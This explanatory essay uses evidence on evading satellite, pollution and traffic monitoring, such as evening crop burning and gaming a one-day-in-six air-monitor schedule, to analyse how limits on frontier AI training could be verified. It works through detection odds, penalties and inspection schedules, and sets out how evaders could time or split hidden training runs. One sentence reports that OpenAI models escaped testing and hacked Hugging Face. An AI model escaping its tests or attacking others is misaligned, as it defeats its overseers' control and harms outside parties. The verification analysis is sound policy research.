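# What evasion of satellite and aerial monitoring teaches about verifying limits on frontier AI development

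## How satellite enforcement works and what an AI verifier would watch

Governments use satellites to enforce rules about where people may clear forest, burn fields or fish. People who want to break the rules can learn what the satellites miss and plan around it. In northern India, for example, many farmers burn leftover rice straw every autumn despite the risk of a fine, and the smoke adds to the smog over Delhi. Hiren Jethva, an atmospheric scientist at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, has tracked the fires for about a decade. Most used to start between 1 and 2 p.m., but most now burn between 4 and 6 p.m., after the satellites used for the official count have passed.

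People would probably try to evade limits on AI too. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and some researchers and officials want governments to be able to limit how companies and states develop them. Such a limit needs verification, a way for one party to check that another is complying. No treaty of this kind exists yet, so there is little direct evidence on how people would try to get round one. But farmers, ship crews, city governments and states with secret weapons programmes have been evading monitors for decades, and researchers have often measured that evasion.

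### From image to penalty

Satellite enforcement is a chain of steps. A satellite records an image, software flags something suspicious, and an agency issues an alert with its location. An official then has to inspect the site. If the official confirms a violation, the authorities still have to impose a penalty and collect it.

Punjab's pollution control board publishes enough figures to follow a season of alerts through this chain. According to IANS's *Punjab records 6,433 stubble-burning incidents; fines cross Rs 1.12 crore* (2026), the authorities had recorded 6,433 fires by 16 November 2026. They had inspected 5,721 fields and confirmed burning at 2,524 places. They had opened 2,252 fine cases worth 11.3 million rupees (about 5,000 rupees each) and collected 36% of the money, or roughly 630 rupees per recorded fire. They may still collect more, and the state also registered 1,971 criminal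 cases and put marks in the land records in 2,066 cases.

More cases are lost at the field inspection than at any other stage. Officials confirmed nothing in more than half of the inspected fields, and the reason isn't clear from the figures. Some alerts may have been false, some farmers may have ploughed the ash under before anyone arrived, and some inspectors may have been lenient. Faster alerts would help if ploughing is the main reason, because they shorten the detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and the moment an enforcer knows of it. They won't help much if the main reason is leniency. Farmers ultimately care whether detection will lead to a penalty that matters. Their expectation that it will is the system's enforcement credibility, which better imagery doesn't improve when cases fail after the alert.

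Officials also found signs of burning in 294 fields for which there had been no satellite alert at all.

### What a sensor misses

Satellites miss some fires partly because of their resolution, the size of the patch of ground that one pixel covers. When measuring heat, MODIS, an older NASA instrument, has pixels about a kilometre wide, and its successor VIIRS has pixels about 375 metres wide. A fire much smaller than a pixel can still register because it is so much hotter than the land around it, but below some size it barely changes the pixel's average and goes undetected. A system's detection threshold is the smallest violation that it can register, or that the agency behind it chooses to count.

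Timing matters as much. MODIS and VIIRS fly on polar-orbiting satellites, less than 1,000 kilometres up, that cross any given place at about the same hours each day. Deccan Herald reports that India's official fire count relies on passes between 10.30 a.m. and 1.30 p.m. The rest of the afternoon is a monitoring gap, meaning a time, place or category that the system does not observe. Jethva found the late fires with a South Korean geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator and collects data every 10 minutes. But it orbits 36,000 kilometres up, so each heat pixel is about two kilometres wide, and it also misses small fires.

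Cloud blocks both visible light and heat. Jagran, a Hindi-language newspaper, reported in November 2026 that cloud had disrupted satellite monitoring of fires over Punjab and Haryana during the burning season. Radar satellites send out their own microwaves and can work through cloud, but a radar image shows shapes and surfaces, not heat.

The last property is administrative, in that a violation can fall outside the category an agency counts even when the agency, in principle, has a picture of it. CEEW, an Indian research institute, describes finding fires from orbit either by their heat while they burn or by the scars they leave. A field that burned at 5 p.m. is cold by the next midday pass, so it is missing from a count of hot spots, although its scar may be visible to another satellite.

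Displacement occurs when monitoring moves a violation to another time, place, size or category instead of ending it. It looks like success to the enforcer. Punjab's official count of farm fires has fallen by almost four-fifths since 2023, but Business Standard's *Farm fires fall on paper, but are satellites missing evening-hour burning?* (2026) describes an open dispute about how much of that fall is real.

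### Why training a model leaves traces

Software is much harder to photograph than a fire, but training a frontier model takes a lot of physical equipment. Developers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers until the model's output improves. This takes so much arithmetic that they spread it over thousands of specialised chips and run them for months. The chips need a building and a large supply of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat that cooling equipment has to carry outside. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that commercial satellites with pixels of less than a metre could identify specialised cooling units, and that infrared sensors could detect the heat.

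Rules about training usually use a compute threshold, an amount of computation or hardware above which they apply. For training runs, the threshold is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform over the whole run. Two laws already use such thresholds, though neither caps the size of a run. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then assess risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

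A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have applied to some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

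It helps to convert these thresholds into hardware. An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as a standard unit in this field, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose that a real run gets 40% of that, lasts 100 days, and draws 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. Dividing each threshold by what one chip does in 100 days (about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP) gives rough figures:

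| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect above the threshold | H100s for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, lower threshold | 10²² | approval and monitoring | 3 | 4 kilowatts |
| Draft treaty, upper threshold | 10²⁴ | prohibition | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | presumption of systemic risk | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | safety and transparency duties | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |

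Newer chips or a longer run would bring these numbers down, but the gap between the thresholds is wide. A run at the Californian threshold needs an industrial building with a large grid connection, while one at the lower treaty threshold fits in a cupboard, where no satellite could find it. The choice of threshold therefore mostly determines which kinds of monitoring are useful.

Scher and colleagues deal with this by limiting hardware as well as runs. Their draft bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (computing capacity measured in H100s) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the assumptions above, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about two years with faster 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. They would reach 10²² FLOP in under three weeks, so the hardware limit protects the ban much better than it protects the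 monitoring requirement.

FLOP counts are also only a proxy for capability, which is what people worry about. Algorithms and data improve, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in a few years will be more capable than one trained with that much today. Regulators could lower the threshold, but then they would have to detect training runs with smaller footprints. The draft treaty tries to slow the improvement by restricting some research. Research leaves almost nothing to see from above, so Scher and colleagues turn to interviews and whistleblowers to verify those restrictions.

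### Completeness and correctness

An AI verifier would have two tasks, and most arguments about whether verification works concern one or the other. It would have to show that the other side has declared all its relevant chips (completeness) and that the declared chips do what their owner reports (correctness). Both terms come from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors check the same two things about a country's declaration of its uranium and plutonium. A secret training run in a data centre the verifier knows about is a correctness problem, while an unreported data centre is a completeness problem, and the chips inside it are undeclared compute.

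Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, draw almost the same line, between declared and undeclared uses of chips. (They put the secret run at a known site on the undeclared side, which makes sense if one starts from uses rather than from chips.)

Completeness is hard to verify because it requires showing that nothing is undeclared across a whole country, or the whole world. Correctness is easier in one respect, because the verifier knows which site to check. But the owner won't want a rival to see its models, data or code, so the verifier has to learn what the chips did without learning much else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one approach, called "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, the verifier checks it, and the owner then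 has to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run.

How strict the accounts need to be depends on the size of the training run the verifier wants to rule out. A site with 10,000 H100s has 24 million chip-hours over 100 days. On the same assumptions as in the table, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million of them, or 29%, so fairly loose accounts would be enough to detect it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only 2.9%. To rule that out at one site, the verifier has to account for more than 97% of the chip-hours, and an owner with several sites could split the run between them.

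### The schemes

Proposals for watching AI differ mainly in which of the two tasks they serve and how much cooperation they need. Those that a state can carry out without the other side's consent are called national technical means.

An AI verifier would use satellite images to check that declarations are complete, by looking for data centres that nobody declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses such images to check what states report and to plan its visits. Baker and colleagues rank satellite imaging as a supplement to more robust methods.

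A verifier can instead track the chips. Inspectors can count them and install cameras, or a chip can prove its rough location by answering a signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because many ordinary-looking sites could act as one large site through distributed training, in which separate groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally.

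Grid monitoring means looking for electricity use that no declared activity explains. An analyst who can measure the energy going into a site accurately enough can estimate how much computing happens there. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse monitoring to catch only large violations.

At declared sites, the verifier could install equipment. Baker and colleagues describe taps on the cables between chips, power meters, and security features inside the chips. Most of this hardware still needs development. The verifier could also rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think a verification system for data centres is possible within a few years if states make a serious effort. But Baker and colleagues warn that until the research advances, an evader could probably bypass the technical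 layers.

Inspectors enter sites in person, either on routine visits or on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites the verifier suspects. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to chips at first, until better devices can replace some of the inspectors.

Whistleblowing is the cheapest scheme and needs no new technology. A large training project involves many people, any of whom might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected through their information. It is much less clear whether such a reward would tempt an engineer in a secret state programme. Baker and colleagues say only that the effect depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

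### The politics in late 2026

Until recently, a small research community did nearly all of this work. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that, according to experts, a company that slows down alone falls behind less careful rivals, so the companies want a neutral party to verify that everyone is slowing down at once.

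At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries need common methods "to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

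The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are further apart. In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). But on 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global AI rules while President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Researchers are preparing in case the politics change. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) sets out ways the two governments could turn AI commitments into claims that each could check.

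The newest commitment shows why that work is needed. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that the two presidents want humans to stay in control of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, and a promise about who makes a decision inside a command centre leaves no physical trace comparable to that of a 40-megawatt training run.

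## The theory of inspection: when evading pays

An AI developer considering a forbidden training run faces roughly the same decision as a farmer considering illegally burning straw. Each must weigh the potential gain against the chance of being caught and what they would lose. Game theorists have studied this decision since the 1960s, mostly for arms control. *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) treats treaty verification as a game between an inspector and an "inspectee", who decides whether to comply based on what the inspector is likely to do.

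### The deterrence condition

In the simplest version, the inspectee either complies or violates. Set the value of complying at zero. A violation that nobody detects brings a gain G, a detected one costs a penalty L, and P is the probability of detection. On average, a violation is then worth

(1 − P) × G − P × L

which is negative when P is greater than G / (G + L). Below that point, evasion pays. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, takes this condition from Avenhaus and Canty's book and uses it to think about how hard a verifier should look for hidden AI chips.

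The detection rate needed to deter evasion depends only on the ratio of penalty to gain, so the condition also applies to states, whose penalty might be sanctions or a rival resuming its own programme. The verifier has to catch half of all violations if the penalty equals the gain, but only one in ten if the penalty is nine times the gain.

P has to cover every step from image to penalty, though. Most of Punjab's recorded fires never led to a fine case, so a farmer who was certain to be seen could still reasonably expect to go unpunished.

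The condition also assumes that a violator who is caught loses the gain. That's plausible if inspectors stop a training run halfway, but much less so if the developer has already finished the model and copied it. A violator who keeps the gain expects G − P × L, so deterrence requires P to be greater than G / L, which is possible only if the penalty is larger than the gain. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) uses this version for speeding, where a driver who gets a ticket still keeps the time saved.

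### What current fines could deter

California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a safety incident or breaks its own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

Suppose a developer expects to gain $1 billion from one such violation. The threshold is 1,000 / 1,001, so California would have to catch 99.9% of violations to deter it. That figure assumes a developer loses the gain when caught, but the penalty clause doesn't take the gain away. A developer that keeps it is $999 million ahead even if detection is certain and the fine is the maximum. Fines for several violations would add up, but it would take a thousand violations for them to match the gain.

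According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, contrasts the reduced cap with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

A 2026 copy of the California Legislature's text still gives the $1 million cap, but there is pressure to change the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law after its own models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The state's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill meant to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to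 strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). California has also enacted two laws that set up a state-recognised system of AI auditors (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Auditors could raise the chance of detection, the other half of the condition.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, that power began in August 2026. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which lowers the required detection rate to 62.5%. The Commission can also request that a provider withdraw a model from the market, and can fine it for refusing. Withdrawal may matter more than the 3% fine because it removes at least the commercial part of the gain.

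| Maximum penalty, against a gain of $1 billion | Amount | Detection rate needed if the violator loses the gain | If the violator keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 99.9% | no rate is enough |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), repeat violation on a $100 million run | $30 million | 97.1% | no rate is enough |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 62.5% | no rate is enough |
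| Hypothetical fine of three times the gain | $3 billion | 25% | 33% |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. A company that breaks the law also risks its reputation and a harsher law, so it would be unfair to conclude that SB 53 has failed. But a treaty limiting training runs that copied its penalty clause would rely almost entirely on reputation and the threat of harsher rules to deter violations.

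### Why a bigger penalty may not help

The economist Gary Becker argued that a maximum penalty combined with minimal detection effort deters best. Dominic Spengler, of the University of York, recounts the political scientist George Tsebelis's objection that Becker treats the chance of detection as given, whereas inspectors decide how hard to look depending on how much cheating they expect.

Suppose that a visit costs the inspectorate $50,000 and that catching a violation is worth $5 million to it. A visit is then worthwhile only if more than 1% of sites are in violation. When violations are rarer than that, the inspectors stop visiting, and violations become more common. In equilibrium the violation rate is 1%. That rate depends only on the cost of a visit and the value of catching a violation, so if legislators raise the penalty tenfold, the inspectors visit less often and the violation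 rate stays the same.

This result depends on inspectors deciding each time whether to visit. An inspectorate can keep P above the threshold if it commits to a visit rate in advance and convinces everyone that it will stick to it. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. In a treaty, it could mean a fixed number of visits every year, with a budget that doesn't shrink after several years without a violation.

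### How many sites to visit

Suppose that k out of N possible sites hide a violation, and that inspectors choose where to go at random. One visit misses with probability 1 − k/N. The chance that n independent visits all miss is (1 − k/N)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one violating site is

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

With 10 violating sites among 1,000, inspectors need about 298 visits for a 95% chance. The formula lets them draw the same site twice. If they cross each site off the list after visiting it, 258 visits are enough. On that better procedure, the numbers for 1,000 possible sites are:

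| Violating sites | Visits for a 90% chance | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 950 | 990 |
| 10 | 205 | 258 | 368 |
| 100 | 22 | 29 | 43 |

So random visits work poorly for finding one large secret data centre but well for finding a project scattered over a hundred small ones. This helps a verifier, because satellites can find large data centres. An evader who splits a training run to hide from satellites needs more sites, and each extra site gives inspectors another chance to find the project.

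The 95% is the chance of finding at least one site, which is what matters if all ten belong to one evader. If they belong to ten unconnected owners, each owner faces only a 26% chance of a visit. The penalty must then be almost three times the gain to deter them, whereas a penalty of about a nineteenth of the gain is enough to deter the single evader. Inspection by sampling is therefore much better at deterring one large conspiracy than many small cheats, and farm fires are closer to the second case.

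Even a visit to the right site can fail, because the operator might switch the chips off, move them or disguise the racks as ordinary servers. If such visits succeed only half the time, Parshall calculates that inspectors need about twice as many visits when there are many sites to find. If there is only one, they would have to go through the whole list more than four times to have a 95% chance of finding it. These figures assume that each visit has the same chance of success, but a site that fooled the first inspector will probably fool the second, and repeat visits will never find a site that is perfectly hidden.

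The easiest improvement is to shorten the list of sites to inspect. If inspectors can use satellite images or electricity records to cut 1,000 possible sites to 100 without losing any of the ten, 25 visits give the same 95% chance. For the US power grid, Parshall's estimates range from 10 to about 24,000 visits a year, depending on the size of the training run and of the sites. But an evader who understands the filter will choose sites that it rules out, so inspectors need to keep some random visits for those sites.

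### Catching a run before it ends

An inspector who finds a training run after it has finished may still be able to punish the developer, but the model already exists. To prevent the model from being built, inspectors have to detect the run before it finishes.

The simplest assumption is that the chance of discovery stays constant, so a run still hidden after four months is as likely to be found in its fifth month as it was in its first. If the mean lag before discovery is m months, the chance of discovery within t months is 1 − e^(−t/m). With a mean lag of six months, the verifier catches a 4.5-month run before it ends about 53% of the time and a 24-month run about 98% of the time.

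This difference greatly changes the penalty that the deterrence condition requires. If evasion would gain $1 billion, the penalty must be about $895 million when the chance of detection is 53%, but only about $19 million when it is 98%. Alternatively, the verifier could work faster. It would need a mean lag of six weeks to catch 95% of 4.5-month runs, while eight months would be enough for two-year runs.

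Assuming a constant chance of discovery overstates the risk of being caught when inspectors come at fixed intervals. If they visit once a year on a known date, a 4.5-month run that starts the day after a visit finishes before the next one, so the chance of detection is zero. If they visit at unpredictable times that average once a year, the chance is 31%. The LessWrong post *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* raises the same worry about AI, that inspectors who check data centres periodically may struggle to catch a fast enough run. The next section looks at field evidence on how people respond to predictable schedules.

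The assumption can also be too pessimistic. A large run leaves traces before it starts, because someone has to buy chips, find a building and arrange electricity. If that takes a year, the verifier has a year more to detect the run than these figures allow.

### The longest useful run

The length of a secret run therefore matters. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argue that technical progress sets an upper limit, because a developer who starts today is stuck with today's chips and methods, and a rival who waits can overtake with better ones.

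Their basic model has a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline T, who has to choose a starting date S. The computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year. The total computation by the deadline is proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

because a later start means better chips but less time to use them. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives T − S = 1/g. When more than 1/g years remain, waiting a little longer improves the chips by more than it costs in lost time, and when less remains it doesn't.

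Sevilla and colleagues put the growth rate of chip performance per dollar at 0.28, which gives a longest run of about 3.6 years. Better algorithms have the same effect as better chips, so the rates add. Including algorithmic progress (0.54) lowers the limit to 1.2 years, and also including budget growth (1.03) lowers it to 6.5 months. Epoch AI, the research organisation that Sevilla leads, later assumed faster algorithmic progress but left out budgets, reasoning that developers can add new chips during a run. It estimated a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. It also found that actual training times had grown about 1.4-fold a year and would reach the limit around 2027.

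Parshall uses the formula to estimate that the longest useful training run is about 4.5 months at today's rates of progress and budget growth. It would be about two years if a treaty slowed progress to 6% a year in chips and 50% in algorithms, and growth in spending to 3%. The lag calculation above uses these two run lengths, so by this argument a treaty that slows research also gives verifiers more time.

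An evader with two years available, however, can do the same computation with fewer chips. On the assumptions of the earlier table, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2,100 H100s over 4.5 months but only about 400 over two years. The longer run gives the verifier more time to find the site, but the smaller site is harder to find. If the monthly chance of discovery is proportional to the number of chips, these effects cancel, and the verifier catches 53% of runs in both cases. Extra time helps the verifier only if discovery depends on something that doesn't shrink with the site, such as an employee who might talk in any given month.

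The model is also open to doubt. The LessWrong post mentioned above reports that past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's limits, but that the data didn't support the model's account of how researchers choose a run's length. A state that wants one particular capability and doesn't care whether a competitor could have built it more cheaply has less reason to stop at 1/g. By contrast, Sevilla and colleagues point out that developers who rent chips have an incentive to use a great many for a short time just before the deadline. Their secret runs could be much shorter than 4.5 months, although they would need a cloud company that doesn't notice the runs or doesn't report them.

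### When to announce inspections

Although a known schedule is easy to avoid, inspectors can sometimes deter more people by announcing whom they will check. Eeckhout and colleagues show this with an example of 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would do so unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of being checked, which deters nobody, and 50 people offend. If they instead announce that they will check all 50 people with brown eyes and nobody else, no brown-eyed person offends. Only the 25 would-be offenders with blue eyes do, so crime falls by half with the same number of checks.

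More generally, the best way to allocate checks depends on how the share of offenders falls as the chance of a check rises. If the first few checks deter most people, the police should spread them evenly. If people hardly react until detection is nearly certain, the police should concentrate their checks on one group and tell that group about it. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that dividing people into more than two groups brings no further improvement.

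Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, reaches a similar result by comparing exams with speed traps. He argues that teachers should announce exactly what the exam covers to students who find learning hard, and keep it vague for those who learn more easily. By the same logic, when detection is expensive, police should announce where they are.

An AI evader with a billion dollars to gain and a small fine to fear hardly reacts until detection is nearly certain, which seems to favour concentrating inspections. But the eye-colour example works because people can't change their eye colour. If offenders can move from the watched group to the unwatched one, concentration displaces offences. Eeckhout and colleagues consider this problem in their own application, announced speed checks on motorways in the Belgian province of East Flanders. Few drivers there would bother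 to avoid a check, because they would have to take slow country roads, or travel up to three hours earlier or later to save about three minutes.

A data centre can't move, so a verifier loses little by announcing that it will watch a declared site closely all year. But the operator can send the work over a network to undeclared chips, and a verifier searching for those should not reveal which province it will search this year. Announced, intensive monitoring is therefore a good way to check that declarations are correct, provided that another method checks that they are complete.

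The Belgian police announced a stretch of motorway and a six-hour period, but not which direction of traffic they would check or the position of the radar, which they usually hid. Similarly, a verifier could publish how often it visits each kind of site but keep the dates secret.

Advance notice of a particular visit also gives the offender time to clean up. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* models offenders who can pay to avoid detection. The best fine is always the maximum when inspections are a surprise, but a lower fine is sometimes better when they are announced. One plausible reason is that a high fine makes it worth spending more on concealment.

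### Whether evaders know the odds

All of these results assume that evaders are rational and know their chances. The Belgian records allow a rough check. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that on one of the main motorways, a driver had about a 25% chance of passing a working radar during an announced check, against 1 or 2% otherwise. Their totals for 2000 to mid-2003 imply that 2.9% of vehicles passing the radars were ticketed during announced checks and 3.5% during unannounced ones. That is a small difference for a more than tenfold change in risk. The comparison ignores variation between roads and times of day, and the result is reversed in the first half of 2003. Many drivers probably never heard the announcements.

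Drivers near Prague seem to have known even less. Officials in one suburb sent tickets only to people driving at least 14 km/h over the limit, and never published that threshold. Drivers did not bunch just below it, as they would have if they had worked it out.

AI developers and governments are better placed than motorists to learn the odds of being caught, because they can hire analysts and they make one very large decision instead of hundreds of small ones. The late fires in northern India suggest that even farmers can learn a satellite's timetable when it stays the same for years. Still, people who want to go ahead with a project may convince themselves that nobody will notice. If the true chance of detection is 80%, a penalty of a quarter of the gain is enough to deter someone who knows it. Someone who believes the chance is 40% will go ahead unless the penalty is one and a half times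 the gain. An effective verifier should therefore want evaders to know its success rate, and could publish the results of tests in which a friendly team tries to hide chips. A weak verifier has reason to hide its success rate, and some criminologists explain police crackdowns as a bluff that works because offenders overestimate the risk.

Evaders can also misjudge the gain, and for AI this may be the bigger problem. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from one model might think that advantage worth a hundred times any penalty it could face. To deter it, the verifier would have to catch 99% of violations, which is unrealistic if some visits fail. Against such a government, detection is useful mainly if it comes early enough for other countries to stop the training run or respond to it.

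## Natural experiments on predictable gaps in monitoring

In theory, a developer who knows the date of an annual inspection can fit a 4.5-month training run between two visits. It is harder to establish whether people really plan around a timetable. The evening fires in northern India look like a response to the satellites' schedule, but farmers might have other reasons to burn then. A regulator's own records don't help much because they cover only the times when it was watching, so a researcher needs a second sensor that kept working during the gap.

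Even with a second sensor, comparing monitored with unmonitored times can mislead. Regulators often monitor because they already suspect wrongdoing, so monitored times can look worse even if everyone behaves better when watched. The best solution would be to switch monitoring on and off at random. Few regulators would agree to that, but occasionally the calendar or the sun determines when monitoring happens, which works nearly as well. Economists call this a natural experiment, in which something outside the researcher's control divides days, places or people into groups that differ only in what the researcher wants to study.

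Some US air-quality monitors, for example, run every sixth day, so they sample each day of the week once every 42 days. We would not expect traffic, factory shifts or weather to follow a six-day cycle. If pollution does, the monitoring schedule is the likely cause.

Sunset can serve the same purpose at sea. In the Netherlands it moves from about 4.30 p.m. in December to about 10 p.m. in June, while a ship's crew can keep the same working hours all year. If crews start dumping oil hours earlier in December than in June, they are probably responding to darkness rather than the time of day.

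These natural experiments measure how people respond to a gap they know about. They can't measure the total number of violations, because a ship that dumps as much oil by day as by night adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. Finding no difference could mean that everyone obeys the law or that violators don't bother to hide. The evidence comes from American local governments and commercial ships, and a state hiding a strategic project would have far more money and a much stronger motive to evade monitoring.

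### One day in six

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in outdoor air. From 2001 to 2013, one limit was a three-year average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre for PM2.5, particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres. When a county exceeds a limit, its state has to impose stricter rules there. New factories must install the cleanest available technology whatever it costs, and the area can eventually lose federal road funding. Local officials therefore have almost as much reason as factory owners to worry about the pollution readings.

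Most monitors in that period collected particles on a filter, which staff had to fetch and send to a laboratory. Running a site every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for running it one day in six, so the EPA let many sites use the cheaper schedule. At the end of each year, it published the next year's monitoring dates on its website.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) checked what happened on the other five days. NASA's Terra satellite passes over the United States at about 10.30 every morning, whether or not the ground monitors are running. Its MODIS instrument estimates how much particle pollution is in the air from the particles' effect on sunlight, in squares 10 kilometres wide. Zou matched 13 years of these estimates to 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties.

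Pollution was about the same on all five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth, when monitoring took place. Unmonitored days were 1.6% dirtier on average, roughly the difference between weekdays and weekends. Controlling for weather, season and site didn't change the figure.

| Comparison in Zou's data | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| All sites monitored one day in six | 1.6% |
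| Sites that later closed, while they were running | 2.1% |
| The same places after closure | none detected |
| Sites monitored one day in three | under 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Sites monitored every day, on the same six-day calendar | none detected |
| Monitors for pollutants with no legal limit, mostly one day in six | none detected |
| One-day-in-six sites after a month above 15 micrograms | over 7% |
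| Six-day cycles with a public air-quality warning | 5 to 7% |

The null results are as important as the main result. More than 800 sites measure hazardous pollutants that have no legal limit, mostly on the same calendar, and the air around them was no cleaner on monitored days. So the pattern appears only where a bad reading can lead to a penalty. It also disappeared after a monitoring site closed. Because the EPA's calendar covers the whole country, Zou could tell which days a closed site would have been monitored, and those days were no longer cleaner than others.

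An average gap of 1.6% is small, but it includes many places that were in no danger of breaking the limit. Where the air had been well below the limit in the previous month, there was no gap at all. Where it had been above the limit, the gap was over 7%. Suppose that a county's ground-level pollution was always 7% higher on unmonitored days. If its monitor recorded an average of exactly 15 micrograms, the true average would be about 15.9, and a county in violation would appear to comply. (The real error could be larger or smaller, since the satellite takes a morning snapshot of the whole column of air, while the monitor collects particles at one spot for 24 hours.)

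After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it would have run and barely changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days and operating as normal on the rest, so those emissions were avoided rather than moved to unmonitored days. The monitoring made the air slightly cleaner one day in six, but it gave the EPA a misleading picture of the other five.

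It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA judges a whole county, so a single factory gains little by cutting its emissions alone, and factories don't usually have last month's readings available. Local agencies do, and they issue "Action Day" warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy when the agencies expect bad air. The agencies have some discretion over when to issue them. Zou looked at 6,232 warnings from 2004 to 2013 and found that agencies were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The warnings reduce traffic by 1.5 to 3%.

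This is fairly direct evidence that some local governments took part, but it explains only a little of the gap. Zou estimates that the calendar influenced about 100 warnings in ten years, far too few to account for a pattern across more than a thousand sites. Some of the rest may have come from industry. Large gaps were more common in counties with many jobs in wood products, an industry whose plants run at about 60% of capacity and can easily shift production by a day. Power plants emit more particles, but many run around the clock, and large gaps were not notably more common in counties with many power-plant jobs. The evidence that officials coordinated with factories remains circumstantial, because none of it shows an official asking a plant to cut production.

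Zou doubts that monitoring on random days would work well with filters, because staff need time to prepare each sample. The EPA could draw the dates a year ahead, but it would have to give them to the local agencies, some of which seem to have helped to game the old schedule. Monitoring more often looks more promising. At sites that ran one day in three, the gap almost vanished, even though the EPA tends to use more frequent schedules where the air is dirtier and the temptation to game them is greater. But Zou still found a response at some of these sites if they were far from any daily monitor. Continuous instruments would leave no schedule to game, but at the rate of replacement when Zou was writing, the PM2.5 network would not be fully continuous until 2035.

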